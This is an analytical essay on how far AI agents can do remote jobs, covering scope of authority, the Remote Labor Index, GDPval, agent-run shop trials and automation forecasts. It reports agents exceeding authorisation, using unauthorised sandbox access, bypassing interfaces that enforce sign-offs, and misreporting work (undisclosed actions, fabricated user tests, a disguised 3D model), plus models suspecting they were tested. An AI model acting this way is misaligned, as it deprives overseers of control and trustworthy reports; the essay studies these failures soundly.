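Confirmation works best when the agent rarely needs it. If the agent writes 200 customer emails a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, she spends an hour and 40 minutes approving them. She will probably start approving them unread, which makes the safeguard useless.

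### Staying within the job

Permissions set the limits of what an agent can do, but its task normally calls for much less. An analyst who can open the customer database shouldn't change customers' addresses just to make her chart tidier. An agent's scope is the part of its powers that a task authorises it to use.

In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a harmless case of an agent doing more than he expected. He asked it to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared in his program, then left his desk. When he came back, it was opening browser windows on his computer to investigate, which he hadn't asked for and hadn't thought it could do. He would want the same persistence from a good colleague, as long as it didn't involve something he cared about.

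*OSWorld 2.0* found cases that were less harmless. One agent published a software project without noticing that the files contained a secret key. Another used almost all of a computer's remaining disk space to continue an audio task. In about a third of 216 attempts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface that a user would see. This is often an efficient way to work, and in a test it may do no damage. In a company, though, a form may be slow because it requires a second person's signature, and an agent that bypasses the form could skip that check.

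In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October, because of this problem (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and it did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

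GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at finishing complex tasks and avoiding "laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If the furniture shop's agent can't open the stock database, for example, it should try again and look for a recent copy, but it should not use a colleague's password. Training that rewards only finished reports will reward using the password as well as finding a copy.

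The decision was a surprise partly because the previous model had done so well in testing. OpenAI had built a test from an earlier security incident to see whether models exceed their authorised goal when a task is hard or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a model that passes 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, an agent that meets 100 such obstacles a month would exceed its scope about three times. OpenAI later added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

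Anthropic's models have improved too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in deliberately weakened test environments, Mythos 5 used access it hadn't been given in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict what its models will do outside tests.

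### Why employment depends on it

I think an agent's scope affects whether it can do the job, as well as how safe it is, because using authority is a large part of what an employee is hired to do. The shop's buyer is valuable because she can agree a price with a supplier on the phone and the shop will honour it. If someone else had to approve every price, she would be that person's assistant, however well she negotiated.

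The shop relies on more than a human employee's character, because she has signed a contract and could lose her job, her reputation or, in a bad enough case, her freedom. These give the shop little hold over an agent. It can switch the agent off or complain to the vendor, but only after the money is gone. So the shop has more reason to want evidence in advance that the agent stays within its limits, and it will give the agent less authority until then.

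This would matter little in some jobs. The sales analyst mostly reads data and writes reports, so the shop could let her replacement read the figures but not change them. But a buyer or an office manager spends much of the day making commitments on the company's behalf. A more capable model isn't necessarily fit for that work. GPT-6.1 Astra got better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits.

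OpenAI did release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it is meant for complex professional projects such as building financial models. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. A company could reasonably let it build a financial model, but would want to know what the agent had left out of its report before letting it move money.

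## How much remote work can agents do now?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of freelance projects, is the broadest attempt to measure how often an agent's finished work is good enough to use. The best RLI score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks, experts already rated AI work nearly as highly as professionals' work in 2025. Both results can be right because the two benchmarks contain different work and grade it by different rules.

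### How the RLI works

The Center for AI Safety built the RLI with the data company Scale AI. To choose the projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped those they couldn't test, such as local photography, which needs somebody on site, and search-engine optimisation, which takes time to show results. For each of the 43 remaining categories, they advertised for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work.

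Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 people who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. These freelancers supplied 550 projects at an average price of $41. After several rounds of checking, the researchers kept fewer than half of these and added others from people who had published their work online. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories.

Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the finished work that a professional produced. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The longest took over 100 hours, and the most expensive cost over $10,000. All the projects together cost about $144,000. The average price divided by the average time is about $22 an hour.

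An agent receives the brief and input files and hands in its own deliverable. Three evaluators each spend up to 20 minutes comparing it with the professional's and judging whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They rate it as unacceptable, as good as the professional's, or better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is rated at least as good as the professional's.

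Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists. They found that a deliverable could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they asked for one overall judgment instead.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds. When nearly all the work fails, even careless judges mostly agree. If two judges each passed 3% of projects at random, the chance that both passed or both failed a given project would be

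0.03² + 0.97² ≈ 0.94

Many of the early failures were obvious, so the evaluators were surely not guessing. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical faults, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, with some having more than one of these problems. One kind of failure was an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. But Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as deliverables get more complex.

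### From six projects to 38

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is the public leaderboard. The table gives some of its scores from July 2026, with the number of successful projects each implies.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
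| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on six projects, and the worst succeeded on two. Rankings based on such small numbers are unreliable. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored just 1.25%, behind much older systems, but that score represents three projects, compared with Manus's six.

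To tell weak agents apart, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables. They converted the results into chess-style Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, both far below the professionals, whose score was fixed at 1,000. At those scores, evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time.

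The projects on which agents succeeded were also cheap. The professionals had charged a total of $1,720 for the six that Manus completed successfully. That is 1.2% of the value of the whole set, only half of Manus's automation rate.

By July 2026, scores were high enough to show real progress. If the projects were a random sample of this kind of work, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would be about 12% to 21%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, which could easily be chance.

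Some sources, such as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder explains that the evaluators had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes, so Fable 5 would have scored at least 14.6% on the full set. The government later lifted the restrictions, and the current score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so the Center for AI Safety presumably finished the evaluation.

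Anthropic has since released stronger models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, all of which an agent needs for RLI projects. The July score is therefore probably too low for the best agents of late 2026, though it is hard to say by how much, given that Fable 5 nearly doubled the score of Opus 4.8.

### What changed besides the models

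Better models explain only part of the rise. In 2025, agents could spend at most $30 on each project. Some ran in OpenHands, a general scaffold where agents type commands, while others used a scaffold that let them operate programs through the screen. GPT-5 ran in both and succeeded on four projects with typed commands but only two with the screen. Operating professional software through the screen seems to have given agents no advantage at that time.

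For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, coding tools that programmers use every day, and added screen control to both. Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. It had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip when needed. The budget rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

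The most interesting addition is a critic, a second agent that reviews the finished deliverable as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. Agents needed this help in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of their failures to an inability to check their own work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

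The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results but does not say by how much. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, so most of the difference between their scores in the table should come from the model, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped. Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.6 in having a new scaffold, a new budget and a critic, so the difference between their scores may not come from the model alone.

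This matters little to an employer, who would also use the best scaffold available. It matters more to anyone extrapolating the trend, because developers can get the gain from adding a critic only once, and the next doubling of the score will have to come from something else.

### Why a client would reject the ring

One RLI project is to redesign an engagement ring. The client supplies a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications, and wants the emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with clipped corners) replaced with a marquise-cut one (narrow, with a point at each end). The agent has to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

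To design the ring, the agent must work out the old ring's proportions from the table and the photograph, model the new stone, design a setting to hold it, and light the scene so that the metal looks like gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety calls it unprofessional on closer examination. It singles out the prongs, the small metal claws that grip the stone, which Fable 5 had given a simple rounded shape that showed little effort.

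The prongs are a small part of the picture, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to wear the ring. The points of a marquise stone chip easily, so jewellers often protect them with V-shaped prongs. Fable 5's work might satisfy a client who only wanted an attractive image, but a client who planned to send the 3D model to a workshop would have to pay someone to redesign the setting.

Fable 5 also fell short on the other two projects that the Center for AI Safety shows in detail. One is the bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 had disguised a crude 3D model with a generated picture. The other is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover as the only input file. The newer models' animations were smoother and better synchronized with the voiceover, but a client still wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's version as finished.

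In practice, a client might have written back and asked for better prongs. The RLI is stricter than freelancing because it has no round of revisions. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require interaction with the client. But the test is also more lenient, because real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first draft, while every RLI brief comes from a professional who had already completed the project, and the researchers checked that it contained enough information.

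At launch, agents did best on projects where they could produce the deliverable by writing text or code, or by using an image or sound generator. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated vocals from accompaniment, designed logos, wrote reports and built interactive charts. The average score therefore understates the threat to freelancers who specialise in one of these tasks and overstates the threat to architects.

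### An AI judge that was too easily pleased

The Center for AI Safety built its automatic judge because human evaluation is slow and expensive. The researchers calibrated it on the work of four older systems, setting the pass mark so that it passed about the same share of projects as the human evaluators had (3.3%).

The judge passed newer models far too often. Its pass rate was 17.9% for GPT-5.5, 2.9 times the rate from human graders, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.3 times the human rate.

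The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, whereas the evaluators passed 15. Even if all 15 were among those 43, about 28 of the judge's approvals were wrong. If a company relied on this judge, about two-thirds of the work it accepted would be unusable.

The judge did rank the systems in nearly the same order as the evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical orders). It could therefore help a developer decide which of two agents is better, but not whether either is good enough.

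The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated scores to computer use. To notice that a picture doesn't match its 3D model, the judge has to open the model in the right program and look at it from several sides, which is the kind of work agents do worst. The critic may also have contributed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had revised their deliverables until an AI reviewer stopped objecting, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones AI reviewers miss. The judge's pass mark came from older systems that apparently had no critic. If the critic did contribute, companies that have one agent check another's work could have the same problem.

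### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's answer with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that these professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and that the experts preferred the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases. OpenAI's percentages count ties as well as wins. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, whose best score on the RLI was 2.5%.

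| | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Past projects, mostly from freelancers |
| Typical work | Writing, research, administration | Design, 3D models, video, audio, data |
| Context supplied | Detailed instructions and reference files | A brief and input files |
| Usual deliverable | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Dozens of file types |
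| Rule for success | An expert likes it at least as much as the professional's | A client would accept it, given the professional's as a reference |

The gap probably exists mainly because the benchmarks test different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. The RLI includes some of this work, which is where agents succeeded even in 2025. Most other RLI projects produce something to look at, listen to or play. The RLI also leaves out back-end development, the part of programming that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. Agents are good at programming, so this omission probably lowers their scores.

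How easily a language model can check its work depends partly on the file type. It can write a report and reread it for mistakes, because both steps involve text. It can also write code that creates a 3D model, but to check the result it has to open the file, rotate the model and notice errors such as a wall floating in the air.

Windfall Trust puts more weight on context, arguing that GDPval's tasks come with detailed specifications and need little unwritten knowledge, whereas freelance briefs are underspecified. The description of GDPval is fair, but the contrast with the RLI seems overstated, because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects that could be completed from the brief and files. The advertisement for the tree-care company leaves many choices to the animator but requires no fact that only an employee would know, so an agent that fails at it lacks skill or taste more than information.

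GDPval and the RLI also define success differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Two equally good professionals would each win half of their comparisons if there were no ties, so a GDPval score near 50% means rough equality. On the RLI, an equally good professional should score well above 50%, because a client can accept work that is slightly worse than the original. Professionals would probably still score below 100%, since some would misread a brief, so treating 100% as the human level would make agents look a little further behind than they are.

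An expert's preference for an AI's work over a professional's doesn't establish that the AI's work is usable. She may prefer the AI's financial report because it is clearer and better organised, then find a wrong figure that would stop her sending it to a client. If the professional's report is also flawed, the AI's can win the comparison without being good enough to send.

For the furniture shop, GDPval is the better guide to whether an agent could write the analyst's monthly report from a tidy table, and the RLI to whether it could make a video of a new sofa. Neither would show whether the agent knows that the table counts returned sofas as sold.

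### Regular work inside an organisation

Epoch AI has built a test that comes closer to this. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) collected tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agent has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and the institute grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

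The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. In the institute's earlier trial, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the AI failed all three tasks. The tasks and grading differ, so the two results don't measure a trend.

As with a partial score on *OSWorld 2.0*, a score of 65% doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. A research plan, for example, may have a clear question, a sensible method and a realistic timetable, and still be useless because the data it relies on don't exist. In Hong's test, even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the institute's standard for employees.

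### Agents in continuing roles

Epoch AI's tasks still end when the agent hands in its work. A worker has to deal with the results of earlier decisions, and a few trials were meant to reproduce this.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge and some baskets. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't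 hire the agent to run such a business.

An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discounts, but within days it was offering them again. A test that ended at the announcement would have missed this mistake and made the agent's judgment look good.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and shops in more cities. By then the business had mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to stricter procedures, which required the agent to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

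In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, almost entirely with agents. They helped him build a working product in about three months, but they also told him about user tests that had never happened. When he casually mentioned a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit he had paid for.

All these trials used models from 2025, which are well behind the best current ones. A more recent demonstration shows how much better agents have become at the first day's work in such a role. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a November 2026 test in which the blogger told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter service for people who sell equipment for parks and water projects.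 To find projects before they went out to tender, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also drew up prices and a marketing plan.

Few human employees could do as much in a week. But the goal was a year's income, which depends on whether sales representatives subscribe and renew, and on what the agent does when one of them complains that a project was cancelled months ago. One Useful Thing calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

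### From a share of projects to a share of jobs

Suppose agents could do 16% of all freelance projects. They might be able to do every project for 16% of freelancers and none for the rest, or 16% of each freelancer's projects. In the first case, clients could replace about one freelancer in six. In the second, they couldn't completely replace any freelancer, though they might need fewer of them.

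The RLI can't show which case is closer to the truth, because its freelancers supplied an average of only about one and a half projects each. Early successes cluster in a few kinds of work, which suggests something between the two. Someone who spends all day separating vocals from music might lose most of their work, while someone who produces whole advertisements might lose only the sound editing.

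An employer also takes a different risk with a job than with a project. If the furniture shop commissions a video from an agent and the result is poor, it loses a day and perhaps $50, and can hire a freelancer instead. If the shop gives the agent the analyst's job, mistakes in March can affect what the buyer orders in April, and nobody may see the connection until the wrong chairs have filled the warehouse. An agent that succeeds on one project in six could be worth trying for videos long before it is ready to be tried as an analyst.

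The shop trials come closest to testing that second kind of risk, but they are hard to generalise from. Each involved a particular agent and a particular business, with no human shopkeeper doing the same job for comparison. Anthropic's employees also enjoyed trying to trick the agent, which ordinary customers would do less often. We therefore can't estimate a failure rate for other jobs from a loss of a few hundred dollars in these trials.

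Mazeika and colleagues accept that even an agent with an RLI score of 100% might still do worse than people at the work they left out, such as tutoring, which requires interaction with a client, and project management, which requires a team. The furniture shop's analyst also relies on both kinds of interaction when she asks the finance director what he meant or persuades the warehouse manager to explain a number.

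## When do forecasters expect it?

In November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question. In their written discussion, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063). A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

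They were forecasting what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to use it. In the comments, Kokotajlo wrote that AI able to do nearly all remote tasks would probably come in the same year, and possibly the same month, as AI able to do nearly all physical tasks. He expected AI to take longer to actually replace workers.

Much of the disagreement was about whether language models lacked something that more computing power and tinkering wouldn't supply, as Erdil thought they might. A critic in the comments on *AI Timelines* argued that an AI ready for 99% of remote jobs would have to finish a software project that takes a skilled person a week. He considered this very unlikely within four years, because models had no long-term memory and couldn't work by exploring and revising. Kokotajlo replied that crude workarounds might be enough.

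Kokotajlo seems to have been right about the workarounds. By November 2026, the best models could finish some of METR's week-long tasks by using scaffolds that rely on notes and summaries. But AI is still far from doing 99% of remote jobs, so finishing a week-long project was a much easier milestone than the one it was meant to represent.

The three forecasters have since moved closer together. Cotra wrote in a later comment that agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a few hours. Her timelines had become similar to Greenblatt's, which he put at the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, or about 7 years (√(4 × 13)). Erdil moved his date up to about 2055 and then, in April 2025, to about 2045. Kokotajlo's date has moved slightly later, since in early 2026 he didn't expect AI to replace even an AI company's programmers until mid-2028.

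### Extrapolating to 2027

Aschenbrenner based his 2027 forecast on trends in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He expected hardware and algorithms each to add about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they would multiply effective compute by about ten every year, or about ten thousand between 2023 and 2027. He judged it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

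The trend has held up fairly well. According to Edison's June 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, which was written with a lot of help from AI, an audit a year after the essay found the pace "roughly supported". The step from effective compute to doing a job is weaker, because the furniture shop can't use a trend in computing power to predict whether next year's agent will ask the finance director what he meant.

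In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, a developer releases a cheap remote worker in July 2027. The scenario is one detailed story, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they are highly uncertain.

The forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario concern an earlier step, a "superhuman coder" that outperforms the best human programmers. The scenario's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) uses two methods. One extrapolates METR's time horizons. The other estimates when AI will master existing benchmarks and adds time for the gaps between those benchmarks and real programming. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, got a median of 2027 from the first method and 2028 from the second. A month later, after revisions to both models, his medians were 2029 and 2030, with 80% intervals that ran to 2052 and 2095. Three professional forecasters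 from the company FutureSearch used the benchmark method and arrived at 2032.

A model's dates are only rough guides when a month of corrections moves its answer by two years. The later revisions have gone both ways. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

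*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Unlike methods based on time horizons, it doesn't require knowing how long a horizon an automated coder would need, which nobody knows. The update also estimates that reality has moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the cheap remote worker arrives 27 months after the scenario's publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, it would arrive after 30 to 39 months, between October 2027 and the summer of 2028.

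The update's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that development can be slower than that for non-technical reasons.

The short dates also depend on a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up everything else. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%. A reader who commented on the article extrapolated time horizons and got 2 to 4 years until AI strictly outperforms people on virtual projects. But the reader pointed out that the longest tasks AI now completes are ones a company could split among a large team of people who knew little about the project. The analyst's job at the furniture shop can't be split up that way.

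### Erdil's revenue calculation

Erdil doubts that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research will sustain itself. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that a researcher's job is messy, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Even unlimited artificial researchers would have to wait for chips to run experiments. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

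He therefore looked for an economic trend to extrapolate. He started with what the world pays for remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. With GDP at about $27 trillion,

0.60 × 0.46 × $27 trillion ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying the US figure by four gives $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer jobs of this kind. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, would reach that level. He chose Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

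Buyers spent roughly $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would take between seven and eight doublings, so at one doubling a year, Nvidia would get there in 2032 or 2033. But since early 2023 its growth had looked more linear, with annual revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that rate it would need about 250 years, which Erdil considers far too pessimistic.

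He settled on a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Each doubling then takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the next one takes a year, seven of them take

1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26 years

If the next one takes nine months, the total is 19.5 years, close to Erdil's median of about 20. He gives a 30% chance of full automation within ten years, roughly the time it would take without a slowdown.

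Erdil's multi-decade timelines depend on a severe slowdown, though he writes that any allowance for a slowdown leads to them. If growth fell by 10% per doubling instead of 30%, seven doublings would take about 10 years, and at 20% they would take 15. His main precedent for a severe slowdown is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since then after inflation.

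He reached a similar date by estimating how much computing power will be available. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year on them in 20 years would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second. That is around ten times his estimate for all human brains combined, which assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, equivalent to four million brains.

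This comparison assumes that AI will need about as much computation as a person to do the same work. Erdil argues that computers' advantage shrinks as they take on more human tasks. They are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at multi-step research. The computer-use results from 2026 fit this pattern. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra was only about two and a half times as fast as a person, and Opus 4.8 was hardly cheaper than an office worker.

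### What happened to revenue in 2026

Erdil said he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year or faster for eight years. So far it has grown much faster than that. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 (that month's revenue multiplied by 12) at $30.5 billion. In July, Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic alone had reached $47 billion in May. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year.

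If revenue reaches $200 billion, it will have grown more than sixfold in a year, doubling about every 4.4 months. It would then need to grow another hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, to reach $20 trillion.

| Assumption from the end of 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 4.4 months continues | Mid-2029 |
| Each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last | Mid-2035 |

Applying Erdil's slowdown to newer revenue figures gives a date about ten years earlier than his. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer figures are for AI developers and he used Nvidia's revenue. The $200 billion is also a projection made in the middle of the year.

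The threshold matters as much as the growth rate. Erdil's $20 trillion threshold is the total that employers pay for remote work, but customers would have little reason to switch if AI cost as much as the people it replaced. If AI companies collected a tenth of those wages, the threshold would be $2 trillion, which even the slowing curve reaches around the end of 2028.

Another of Erdil's expectations has fared badly. He found that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, and that this had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. He saw no reason for it to rise dramatically before AI had automated much of the economy. But Wiblin estimates that available computing power is growing about threefold a year, half as fast as revenue. The price of renting an H100, which dates from 2022, rose by 50% in the first half of 2026, even though better chips were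 available.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) concludes that very long timelines now require growth to slow dramatically, and that people who expect this have the burden of proof. That seems right about revenue, but revenue is an indirect measure of how much remote work AI can do. Revenue began to surge when programmers found that coding agents had become dependable. If AI companies are mainly selling help with programming, their growth could slow once they have most of that market, and animators and office managers would still have their jobs. The evidence from 2026 makes Erdil's estimate of 20 years look too long, but it doesn't support a date as early as 2029.

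### Dates for particular abilities

Patel chose events that an employer could check. He gave even odds that AI could do his business's taxes by 2028. He thought that AI's ability to use computers in June 2025 was about where its language ability had been with GPT-2, and that small-business taxes would need the equivalent of GPT-4, which came four years after GPT-2. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as a person does. He had no method in mind, but he thought seven years could be enough to find one, since GPT-1 had appeared only seven years before.

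Kokotajlo agreed with him about the taxes. He expected superhuman coders in early 2028 and thought the two milestones were roughly equivalent. They differed by four years on continual learning, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028.

Patel also thinks that if AGI doesn't come this decade, it will be much less likely to come in any given year after that. Developers have been increasing the computation they use for training by more than four times a year, and supplies of chips, power and money can't keep up with that growth after about 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists reasons AI could take longer than expected, including a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI is unsuited to jobs in some way that its present limitations hide.

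The most direct forecast for a single remote job comes from the Epoch AI essay whose author gave an AI three of his own tasks. One was to rebuild the interactive website of an economic model. He estimated a 10% chance that an AI would do this to his satisfaction on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. A drop-in replacement for him would also need to do the rest of his job.

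A much larger study is more optimistic about individual tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers judge AI's output on text-based tasks from the labour market. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. They project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. A simple extrapolation gives a similar answer. The odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in 15 months, and at that rate they would reach about 11 by early 2030, a 92% success rate.

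Success there means "minimally sufficient quality", and all the tasks are text-based. An agent that succeeds on 92% of independent tasks would complete ten in a row only 43% of the time.

The best score on the RLI was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues launched it and 15.8% nine months later, so the odds of success rose about sevenfold. By the same arithmetic, if the odds kept rising at that rate, the score would pass 50% around March 2027. I wouldn't rely on this projection, because part of the gain came from better scaffolds and the remaining projects may be harder.

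### How much of the spread comes from different events?

Cotra has pointed out that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple their median forecast. Her own estimates for AI research, for example, range from about two years to about five, depending on the milestone. She expects "adequacy", when AI could make some progress with no humans, within a couple of years. "Parity", when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, might take another couple of years. "Supremacy", when research would go faster without people, would follow within a year.

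Forecasts differ more when the question changes from tasks to jobs. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Logically, the two events should be close together, so the wording of the question probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap.

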